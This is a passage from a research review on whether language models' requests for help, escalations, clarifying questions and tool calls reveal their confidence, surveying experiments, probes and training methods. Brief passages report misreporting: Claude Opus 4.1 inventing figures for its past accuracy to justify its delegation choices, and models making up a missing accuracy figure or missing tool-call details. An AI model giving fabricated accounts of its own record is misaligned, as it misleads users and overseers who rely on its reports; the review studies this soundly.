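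The choices do show relative confidence. If, at every price, a model asks for help on about 80% of one group of questions and 50% of another, it is probably less confident about the first group. Only a response to price or reliability could show how confident the model is about each group, and these models barely respond to either.

Asking for help also follows confidence only on average. A model that asks for help on about half the questions in its most confident tenth will often ask about one question and answer another, which it is less sure of, without help.

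### Why the models choose badly

The models could read the terms. In a separate task without knowledge questions, all seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. They failed mainly at combining an accuracy with a cost, and they did better when given both expected scores.

Writing out the scores for a model works poorly when it also has to answer a question. You et al. gave three models a table containing their own calibrated confidence and the expected score from consulting. On the original version of the ARC-Challenge task, the accuracy of the models' own answers, including those they would have given if they hadn't consulted, fell by 5.6 to 35.6 points. Unrelated text of the same length reduced accuracy much less. The table's effect on expected score ranged from a loss of 0.265 points per question to a gain of 0.026, which was not statistically significant.

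Poor arithmetic doesn't explain why a charge would make models ask *more*. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offers one possible reason. Most models in that study undervalued an option that was strictly better than the alternative and came with no inconvenience, and when questioned they often called such offers suspicious. A small charge might therefore make help seem more genuine. But when You and colleagues added a sentence saying that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, asking rose in five of the seven models, by up to 23.0 points, although the help was still free. It seems more likely that extra words about the expert make models consult it more, whatever the words mean.

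You and colleagues then used activation patching to examine how the terms affect the choice inside the network. They ran a model on one question under two sets of terms, copied the internal state at a single layer and position from one run into the other, and measured whether the balance between asking and answering shifted. In 18 of 36 comparisons, copying in either direction shifted the balance as predicted, and by more than random changes of equal size could explain. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, copying the state at the position of the price reproduced the effect of introducing a charge, which in these models was to increase asking. So the price affects the decision in these two models, but in the wrong direction. The copied states differed in price and wording, not in confidence, so these results aren't evidence for or against premise 4, that confidence causes the choice.

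### What training changes

Fine-tuning reduced the errors. You et al. trained three of the models with three different objectives and measured regret, the expected points a model loses by choosing the worse action. Regret fell from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

Much of this improvement may have little to do with weighing the terms. In one control, You and colleagues shuffled the terms that Qwen3-4B saw during training, so that they no longer matched the choices it was learning to make. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% in the corresponding run with unshuffled terms. When the researchers varied the terms of a question around the shuffled version's point of indifference, it almost never changed its choice. It had presumably learned a better fixed policy, such as asking less often.

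The properly trained models responded to the terms, but not consistently. An expert who is right 90% of the time for 0.2 points is worth as much as one who is right 80% of the time for 0.1. You et al. presented groups of three such equivalent offers. A model's three choices differed in 5% to 10% of the groups before training and in 11% to 31% after. A model that ignores the terms is perfectly consistent, and the shuffled control's choices differed in under 1% of groups, so the increase counts less against the trained models than it might seem. Still, an observer would sometimes infer different credences from a model's choices on offers of equal value.

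### Why average accuracy works as well as confidence

You et al. also had an external rule, instead of the model, decide when to ask for help. Eight small models could each answer 2,000 trivia questions themselves or consult Qwen3-32B, whose stated accuracy was 64%. The researchers held all the answers fixed, and the rule chose between the small model's answer and Qwen3-32B's using the small model's stated confidence after calibration. The rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own choices.

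A cruder rule used only each model's average accuracy, so it made the same choice for every question under given terms. It earned 0.185 to 0.276 points more. Using confidence about individual questions never helped, and in some models it lowered the score by up to 0.011 points.

The terms explain part of this, because in seven of the 18 conditions the best choice was the same whatever the model's credence. In four of the seven, the charge for consulting the expert was greater than 0.64, so asking had a negative expected score. In the other three, the deduction applied to answering without the expert, and it was large enough that even an answer the model was certain of was worth less than the expert's.

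In the remaining conditions, confidence can help only if the confidence scores fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a model is right half the time and can consult an expert with 64% accuracy for free. If half its confidence scores are 0.45 and half are 0.55, all are below 0.64, so the model consults the expert on every question under both rules, and its expected accuracy is 64% either way. Gemma-4-E4B is an extreme case, because its calibrated confidence was 0.516 on every question.

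Even widely spread scores can mislead, because the expert tends to find the same questions easy. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the easy half and 20% of the hard half, while the expert is right on 90% and 38%, an average of 64%. A rule that compares the model's confidence with that average keeps the model's answers to the easy questions and consults the expert on the hard ones, for an expected accuracy of (80% + 38%) ÷ 2 = 59%. Always consulting gives 64%. This may be why question-level confidence did slightly worse for some models, although You and colleagues don't test the explanation.

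A system can therefore gain a great deal from good routing without a credence for each question, since one fact about the model, such as that it is right half the time, may be enough. The models may still have question-level credences, even though the average-accuracy rule succeeds without them. In the seven models whose stated confidence varied, lower confidence went with more calls to the expert, though the relationship was weaker than in the main experiment.

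### Passing a question to a teammate

Premise 3 requires ruling out that a model asks because of how a question looks or what it is about. The Delegate Game in Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* does more to test this. A model first sees 50 earlier questions, with feedback on whether a teammate got each one right. It then either answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's correct answers. Delegating carries no penalty, so the model should delegate whenever the teammate is more likely to be right than it is.

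Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific reasoning questions and obscure factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He used a separate test, without a teammate, to measure what each model knew. His controls included the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question, the share of non-alphabetic characters in it and, for the scientific questions, a human rating of difficulty. For models that returned token probabilities, he also had the model estimate how many college-educated people would know the answer. This last control matters because a model might delegate the questions that people find hard without using any information about itself.

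After these controls, the partial correlation between being right in the earlier test and choosing to answer was at most 0.3, so correctness accounted for no more than 9% of the remaining variation in the choices. But correctness is a noisy measure of confidence, because even a well-informed guess can be wrong. When the entropy of the model's answer probabilities replaced correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

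The surface cues often influenced the models' choices at least as much as confidence did, and the models sometimes used them badly. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. When Claude Opus 4.1 was free to explain its choices, it made up figures for its past accuracy that suited them. It claimed to have answered 22% of the earlier questions correctly when it delegated one question, and 64% when it kept another.

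Nearly all of Ackerman's models delegated more to a better teammate, unlike the seven models that You and colleagues tested. This may be because Ackerman's models were mostly larger, or because they saw the teammate's record instead of a stated percentage. Many were still reluctant to delegate. OpenAI's models leaned significantly towards answering the questions themselves in all but one of the comparisons, and Ackerman suspects that training gave them this tendency. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined its own knowledge with its teammate's well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

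Ackerman acknowledges that he may not have removed every surface cue, and that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. He also suggests that the candidate answers may compete directly with the option to delegate as the model produces its response. A model with no strong candidate would then delegate without monitoring anything. When he asked selected models to decide whether to delegate before giving any answer, the relationship with entropy weakened but generally remained, so direct competition probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

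### Escalating to a person

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) estimated how confident each of eight models must be before it acts on its own judgment, a threshold that Ackerman's game doesn't measure. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate to a person. For each case, they were told how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind. All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose.

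From these choices, the researchers estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5 nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so they would mostly escalate even predictions they were told were certain. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Delegation between models can also reflect a general tendency to delegate. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that the two models that delegated most to subagents gained almost nothing from the setup in which they did so, and attributes the delegation to model preference.

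A variable threshold makes it much harder to infer a model's credences from how often it escalates. A model that overrates its chances by 10 points and escalates below 75% behaves exactly like a well-calibrated model that escalates below 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated the two possibilities by comparing how often a model escalated when it was told its accuracy and when it wasn't. Suppose a model escalates 60% of cases when told its accuracy is 70%, and 30% when told it is 90%. If it escalates 45% when told nothing, they would infer that it believes its accuracy is about 80%.

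By this method, the models' average beliefs ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was 75% to 80%. The method estimates beliefs from choices without assuming that the model handles prices correctly, but it does assume that removing the statement changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. It gives a figure for a group of cases rather than a credence about any one of them. Some models' escalation rates also did not fall steadily as stated accuracy rose, which makes the conversion unreliable.

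Reasoning helped models respond to the penalty for an error. When the prompt said that a wrong decision carried four times the penalty of escalating, the right policy was to escalate whenever the chance of being right was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in 62.0% of cases with neither the stated penalty nor extended reasoning, 63.9% with the penalty alone, 61.9% with reasoning alone, and 78.8% with both. The models that You and colleagues tested might likewise have handled the terms better with reasoning.

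DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation, after which it was almost always right, even on a type of prediction it hadn't been trained on. But when they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that in the calculation. At the 4-to-1 price, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. So a model can respond almost perfectly to price without having a useful estimate of its own reliability.

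### Choices that fit the stated terms

Some models come much closer to the expected-score rule. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts for coding tasks, each worth $1 for success and −$1 for failure. The models stated their chance of success and accepted or declined. They were overconfident, but their decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given their stated probabilities. This evidence of rational choice is limited because the payoffs never changed, so the experiment didn't test sensitivity to price, and because the researchers fitted a separate utility function to each model. A model may also make its decision fit the probability it has just stated.

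Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, found that a statement about confidence can change whether a model calls a tool, even when the model didn't write the statement. Near the end of a model's reasoning, they inserted a sentence saying that the model did or did not feel confident in its answer. Across nine open-weight models and two tasks, the models called a tool more often after the sentence of doubt, by a median of 20.6 points. Yet only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, about 2 points more than random selection. Because the inserted sentence carried no information about the question, a model could do better only by disregarding it when it was false, and the models seldom did. A tool call that follows an expression of doubt is therefore poor evidence that the doubt was well founded.

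GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest exception to the failures that You and colleagues found. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to rely on, check or assist imperfect partners, with every probability and price stated. Each scenario had three decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three in 96.9% of the scenarios, compared with 56.5% to 81.5% for the other models. So at least one recent model can satisfy premise 1, that the model understands what help costs and how reliable it is. But the uncertainty was about the partners, and the prompt described it fully, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would weigh its own uncertainty equally well.

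The other six often paid for checks that weren't worth their price. In one scenario, all six bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the models bought in one group of scenarios, 61 could not have improved any later decision.

Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test in 29 of 32 such scenarios. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, though, it pursued useful information only when the prompt presented it as a check. It always bought a worthwhile audit in one version, but in the other it never chose the division of work that would have revealed how good a partner was, because another division was slightly cheaper at first. The unnecessary tests may therefore not mean that it overvalues information in general.

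## Clarifying questions and uncertainty about what is wanted

Only the user can say what a request means, though an expert or a teammate can supply facts. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the model's table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model may read both figures correctly and still not know which one the user wants.

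Suppose a user requests a figure from a table that covers two years, and the model asks which year they mean. The question is evidence that the model is unsure what the user wants, with a credence of perhaps 0.5 for each year, but not that it doubts any figure in the table. A model that can't remember who won a prize has little reason to ask the user, who presumably doesn't know either. An observer who treated every search and every question as a sign of the same low confidence would confuse uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about the facts.

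In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two numbers at each step, one for their confidence in their next action and one for how much the request left out. An agent shopping for a shirt might be unsure because the shop sells many similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a size. When the second number reached a threshold, a program made the agent ask. In simulated household tasks, half of which left something out, the agents' F1 for asking on the right tasks was 73% higher on average than when they reported a single confidence. Some of this gain may have come from the program forcing the question, since it seems to have done this only when agents reported two numbers.

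### Information gain and the value of a question

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes 30 actions to build a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.8 that the user means calendar quarters and 0.2 that the user means fiscal quarters. The right report scores 1, and the user will answer a question truthfully.

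| Score for the wrong report | Expected score from acting at once | Expected score after asking | Value of asking | Entropy before asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| −3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits |

The information gain of a question is the average amount by which the reply reduces entropy, here the entropy of the agent's credences over meanings. The reply removes all the uncertainty, so the gain is 0.72 bits in both rows. But if the trouble of answering counts as a loss of 0.5 points, the agent should ask only when the wrong report scores −3. An agent that asks whenever the gain exceeds a fixed number of bits will ask in both situations or in neither.

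A question can also have high information gain but no value. If the report is equally likely to be for the board or the bank, asking which gives the agent one bit of information. But if both want the same table, the answer won't change what the agent does.

A question's information gain equals the expected rise in the agent's score when that score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true meaning. The agent's expected score is then minus the entropy, so any fall in entropy raises it by the same amount. Information gain is therefore a reasonable measure of a question's value for an agent that only has to report what the user probably means, but not for one that has to act on it.

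As with a search, what we can infer about an agent's credence from its question depends on the stakes. If an agent asks even though asking deducts 0.4 points, we can infer that its credence in its preferred reading is below 0.6 when the wrong report scores 0, but only that it is below 0.9 when the wrong report scores −3.

### Calculating what a question is worth

The idea of weighing a question against the trouble it causes is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to Horvitz's principles for interactive systems, which recommend using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while allowing for the trouble of asking. Dong and colleagues turned the idea into the method described earlier, in which a model states probabilities for what the user might want and a program decides whether any question is worth asking.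 For each possible reply to a question, the model estimates how likely that reply would be if the user wanted each of those things. The program weights these estimates by the stated probabilities to get the reply's overall probability. It then adds each possible reply to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again. The cycle repeats after each real reply until no question is worth asking or the agent reaches a maximum number of questions.

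In the standard theory, a rational agent's probabilities after the possible replies must average out to its probabilities before asking. A model that restates its probabilities after each reply can violate this rule. Suppose a useless question has two equally likely replies, and the model gives calendar quarters a probability of 0.99 after one and fiscal quarters 0.99 after the other. The program will compare 0.99 with the original 0.8 and calculate the question's value as 0.19 points.

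Dong and colleagues tested four domains. Two were the guessing games mentioned earlier, with 100 animals and 15 diseases to choose from. In the third, the agent was given five of a user's past flight choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online for a user whose request lacked details such as size or colour. The main alternative was a confidence threshold, under which the agent kept asking until its stated confidence in the best action was high enough. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on the two guessing games combined. For each penalty per question, the researchers tried nine settings and chose the best alternative.

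| Deduction per question | Best alternative | Score of best alternative | Score of value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

As the theory predicts, the best threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty for asking rose. The method adjusted without tuning and performed best at the three lower penalties. At the highest penalty, however, it did worse than never asking, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. Poor calibration may explain this, because the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, and a right answer about a disease was worth ten times as much.

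In this method, a program decides when to ask. Dong and colleagues also tried letting the models decide, by telling them to ask whenever they weren't confident enough to act. This worked better than never asking, but consistently worse than the more structured methods.

The method also needs a ready-made list of actions and questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues removed this requirement in their system REVOIR, published in September 2026. The model writes several guesses at what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes questions and simulates how a user with one of those wishes would answer each. After every simulated answer, it revises its guesses, drafts a response and scores the draft against the revised guesses. A program asks the best question only if the expected result, after deducting the user's effort in reading and answering, is better than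 the expected result of responding immediately.

REVOIR also allows for users who correct a bad response. Before responding, it can simulate the correction and take into account the information it would provide. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on a set of ambiguous factual questions, allowing the simulated user to make corrections reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections REVOIR needed, but increased the total for every other method.

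Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that chose questions by information gain and another that asked until entropy fell far enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, the other two versions gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The two criteria can therefore differ in practice as well as in constructed examples. In a second test, an agent had to cook meals to suit a user's unstated preferences. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Language models played the users in both tests, and real people may give less helpful replies.

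According to *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), SAGE asks about a missing detail if knowing it would be worth the interruption, while BED-LLM picks the question expected to be most informative. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that has several different language models answer a request and measures the entropy of their answers. As with Rowen's comparison of two models, these models can disagree even if none of them is unsure.

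### Training models to ask

An alternative is to calculate the value of questions only during training, then let the trained model make its own choices. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to assist a separate agent in simulated customer service. After each of the agent's tool calls, the small model could ask the user a question. Its reward was the increase in the average log probability per token that it assigned to a written statement of the user's true goal. Not asking received a reward of 0, and a question that only added distracting text could receive a negative one. During training, the simulated user revealed information only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise a vague question would have received as much reward as a good one.

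Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% when the trained assistant asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained 8-billion-parameter assistant asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was 23.0%. The improvement is modest, and one of the two test sets had only 50 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent that gained most, did equally well with the untrained assistant, which asked about four times as many questions with that agent. The evidence therefore seems stronger that the method avoids useless questions than that it helps agents complete more tasks. The questions also aren't evidence of the agents' credences, because a different model decided to ask them.

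In CIGAsk, a method Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, one model both asks the clarifying questions and gives the final answer. Its training combines three rewards, including one for a correct final answer and one for a useful question, called counterfactual information gain. After the user replies, a frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply in the conversation. The gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and the reward is 0.3 times the gain. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. A reply that shifted probability from the correct answer to a wrong one would count against the question, even if it reduced entropy. The calculation requires the correct answer, so an agent can't perform it in use.

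The last reward trains the model on when to ask clarifying questions. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about a request that human annotators labelled ambiguous, and loses 0.3 if it answers such a request without asking or asks about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request without asking.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous. The last column of the table below is calculated from this percentage and their asking rates.

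| Version of the model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Share of its questions that concerned ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 32.9% | 41.0% | 13% |
| Full CIGAsk training | 87.3% | 26.0% | 39% |
| Without the reward for useful questions | 76.3% | 16.7% | 47% |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 48% |

Only 13% of the untrained model's questions concerned ambiguous requests, compared with 16% of all requests, so a question from it was, if anything, slight evidence that the request was clear. After full training, an observer could learn more about a request when the model didn't ask a question than when it did. Only about 3% of the requests it answered without asking were ambiguous, while most of its questions still concerned clear requests. In the terms used earlier, it came close to asking *when* a request was ambiguous,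 but not *only when*.

CIGAsk also seems to have kept doubt about the request separate from doubt about the facts. On TriviaQA, which it hadn't trained on, its answers from memory scored 56 out of 100, so it often lacked the answer. Yet it asked the user a question on only 5.6% of the items. However, it learned when to ask from annotators' judgements. It may have learned that a question about a table covering two years should mention a year, without ever being unsure which year the user meant.

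### How often models ask unprompted

Without extra training or an external program, models usually ask too few clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. One ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

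Part of this gap can be explained. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so their success at recognising ambiguity partly reflects a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The models were also instructed to answer, and may have assumed the user wanted a guess. Covering several readings would have been sensible too, but such a response would presumably have counted as a direct answer.

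Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often. The passages helped them answer correctly, but an article about one film of *Annie* doesn't show which film the user meant. The models seem to have treated evidence about the facts as evidence of what the user was asking. With passages, most of them almost never asked for clarification when the question was clear.

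These were mostly models from 2025 or earlier, and more recent agents vary widely in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks with missing information, along with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Because every task lacked something, these rates don't measure how often the models would ask about a complete request. *LHAW* (2026), the source of the tasks, reports that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials where it asked any. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which agents tended to make up missing details for a tool call instead of asking for them.

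More reasoning doesn't do much to get models to ask clarifying questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, it asked few questions, and very few at anything above low reasoning effort. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request.

An agent that asks no questions late in a task may still be unsure what the user wants, because the answer may come too late to help. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at different points in a task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the user's goal a tenth of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5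 typically asked their first question about halfway through, when knowing the goal had already lost most of its value.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and language models following building instructions, and finds that people rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording. They often went ahead and then checked with a question like "is this good?" An assistant whose user can easily correct it might reasonably do the same, and a researcher who counted only clarifying questions would miss its uncertainty.

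### Whether asking tracks uncertainty

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the most direct test. A person who could see a target pattern told a model which of 24 puzzle pieces to place, and the model could see the pieces but not the pattern. The researchers replayed recorded instructions to three OpenAI models. They separately had each model state a probability for every piece, and used the entropy of these probabilities to measure its uncertainty.

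GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%, without a threshold or special training to prompt the questions. All three had higher entropy when they asked than when they placed a piece, and the correlations between entropy and asking ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. This supports premise 2 for credences about meaning, but only weakly, since even the strongest correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation. Premise 3 remains open because vague wording might have raised both entropy and asking.

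GPT-5 was moderately good at choosing when to ask questions. It asked about 22.3% of the instructions that had led to a wrong placement in the original recordings, and 11.1% of those that had led to a right one. When the researchers described the pieces in text instead of showing pictures, it asked more often, but the rates for the two kinds of instruction were 29.4% and 26.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

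Poelitz and colleagues then made the task harder in two ways. Vaguer instructions led to more mistakes and raised entropy from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, which is equivalent to an even split among 16 of the 24 pieces. The models also more often held back from placing a piece. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but entropy barely changed and the models held back no more often than before. They often put most of their credence on a wrong piece instead of dividing it among the look-alikes.

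A model that places the wrong piece without asking may have had very little doubt, or may have ignored the doubt it had. Raising the penalty for a wrong placement could help distinguish these cases. As the penalty rises, a model that responds to stakes should start to ask if it finds several pieces plausible. If it is nearly certain of the wrong piece, it should ask only when the penalty becomes very large.

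## Internal confidence and the decision to call a tool

When a model answers without asking, its behavior alone often can't show whether it had no doubt or ignored its doubt. Researchers have therefore begun to look inside the network for a state that registers doubt, and to test whether that state affects the model's choice. Premise 4 of the argument from seeking to credence is that it does. For tool calls, the evidence is still mostly correlational. The experiments that come closest to testing cause and effect are about abstaining, and it is unclear how far their results apply to seeking information.

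### Tool calls compared with need

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues gave four open-weight models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The arithmetic ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of more than 30 single-digit numbers. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If any of the ten answers was wrong, the researchers counted the model as needing the tool for that question. They counted a choice as mismatched if the model called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did. Depending on the model, 26.5% to 54.0% of choices were mismatched on arithmetic, and 30.8% to 41.8% on TruthfulQA.

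These percentages are hard to interpret because they reflect both how well a model's calls track its needs and how readily it calls a tool at all. We can separate the two by using the published counts to calculate how often each model called the calculator when it needed to and when it didn't.

| Model | Mismatched choices | Problems on which it needed the calculator | Called when it needed to | Called when it didn't need to |
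|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 14.5% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 20.9% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 40.6% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.0% | 52.1% | 25% | 31% |

Qwen3-8B had the second-highest mismatch, yet its calls most closely followed whether it needed the tool. It called the calculator 31 percentage points more often when it needed it than when it didn't, about twice the gap for Qwen3-4B, which had the lowest mismatch. Qwen3-8B's mismatch was high because it called the calculator readily but seldom needed it, so its unneeded calls far outnumbered its missed ones. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator slightly less often when it needed it than when it didn't, so a call was weak evidence that it could have solved the problem alone. On TruthfulQA, all four models called more often when they needed to, by 7 to 22 points.

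If a model never called a tool, its mismatch would equal the share of questions on which it needed one. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, that would be 14.5%, compared with 41.7% for the model's actual choices. Never calling would have produced a lower mismatch than the model's own choices in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. But an observer would learn nothing from the behavior of a model that never called, whereas Qwen3-8B's actual calls give some information about what it can do.

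The definition of need is also strict. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a calculator rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. They mention no penalty for calling the calculator, and without one it makes sense to check even a sum the model would probably get right. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, a model that firmly believes a misconception needs to search but has no doubt to act on. A mismatch between need and tool use therefore doesn't show that a model failed to act on its credence.

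### A probe for need and a probe for action

To find out where the mismatches came from, Cheng and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the models' activations as they processed each question. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. One kind predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether the model would call it. The researchers trained one probe of each kind at every layer for each of the last 20 tokens of the question, and tested them on questions not used in training.

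The probes' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 in many middle and late layers of most models. On TruthfulQA, it reached 0.4 in far fewer places. The action probe reached 0.4 over large parts of nearly every network on both datasets.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the need and action directions partly overlapped on arithmetic, but in the late layers at the last token, where the network determines its next word, they were nearly at right angles. In the final layer of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng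 and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise that they need a tool but fail to turn this into a call, which they call a "knowing-doing gap".

The right angle is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two probes can point in perpendicular directions and still give closely related scores. Suppose one activation reflects how many digits a problem contains, another reflects how many steps it takes, and problems with more digits usually take more steps. A need probe that reads only the first activation and an action probe that reads only the second would be perpendicular, but their scores would tend to rise and fall together. The need signal might also influence the choice in the middle layers, where the two directions overlapped. The late layers would then only have to carry the decision forward, so we wouldn't expect the directions to overlap there.

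### Letting the need probe decide

Cheng and colleagues then used the need probe to control two models' tool calls. On held-out questions, a program forced a call when the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise. The table compares the resulting mismatch with the mismatch from the models' own choices. It also gives the mismatch for never calling, which is only roughly comparable because it was calculated from the full set of questions.

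| Model and questions | Model decides | Never call | Need probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The fall from 41.6% to 9.4% is the most striking result, but taking the calculator away would have achieved about 27 of those 32 points without any information from the probe. Llama-3.1-8B's results on arithmetic are better evidence. Neither always calling nor never calling the tool would have brought its mismatch much below 40%, but the probe reduced it to 14.8%, so the model's activations clearly contain a good deal of information about which problems it can solve.

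The case for the knowing-doing gap rests mainly on a further analysis, in which Cheng and colleagues sorted the mismatches by whether the need probe had been right. It had been right in most of them, so they attribute the mismatches to the step from recognising a need to acting on it. However, when a probe decides every call, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. If that rate is about 9% and the model's own choices are wrong on about 42% of problems, the probe must be right in most of the cases where the model is wrong. The analysis therefore mostly restates the finding that the probe predicts need better than the model's calls do, and it doesn't show that the model knows what the probe can detect.

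### Information a model carries but may not use

A probe trained on outcomes can find a pattern that predicts a model's failures even if nothing in the model uses that pattern as a sign of failure. Similarly, a physiotherapist may be able to tell from the way a man walks that his knee will soon give him trouble, even though the man doesn't know it himself.

Arithmetic makes this especially likely. Whether a model can solve a problem depends heavily on visible features such as the number of digits, which the model must represent to attempt the problem at all. A probe trained on the outcomes can learn that the model tends to get products of three-digit numbers wrong. It would then be combining the model's representation of the problem with accuracy data that only the researchers had. Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to detect in arithmetic because the difficulty is visible in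 the question. One good test would be to train a classifier on the text of the questions alone and see whether it predicts need as well as the probe does. Another would be to check whether Llama's activations predict Qwen's failures as well as Qwen's own activations do. If they did, the probe would probably be detecting the problem's difficulty rather than Qwen's representation of its own ability.

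The models' statements about their own needs give little support to the idea that they knew when they needed a tool. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues had each model say whether a tool was necessary before it dealt with the question. On arithmetic, these answers correlated with actual need at only 0.07 to 0.23. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every question. The researchers had relied on probes instead of such answers partly because models have only a limited ability to report on their internal processes. But the models' ordinary calculator calls correlated just as weakly with need, at −0.07 to 0.22, as worked out from the published counts. If information about need barely affects what a model says or does, there is little reason to call it a belief.

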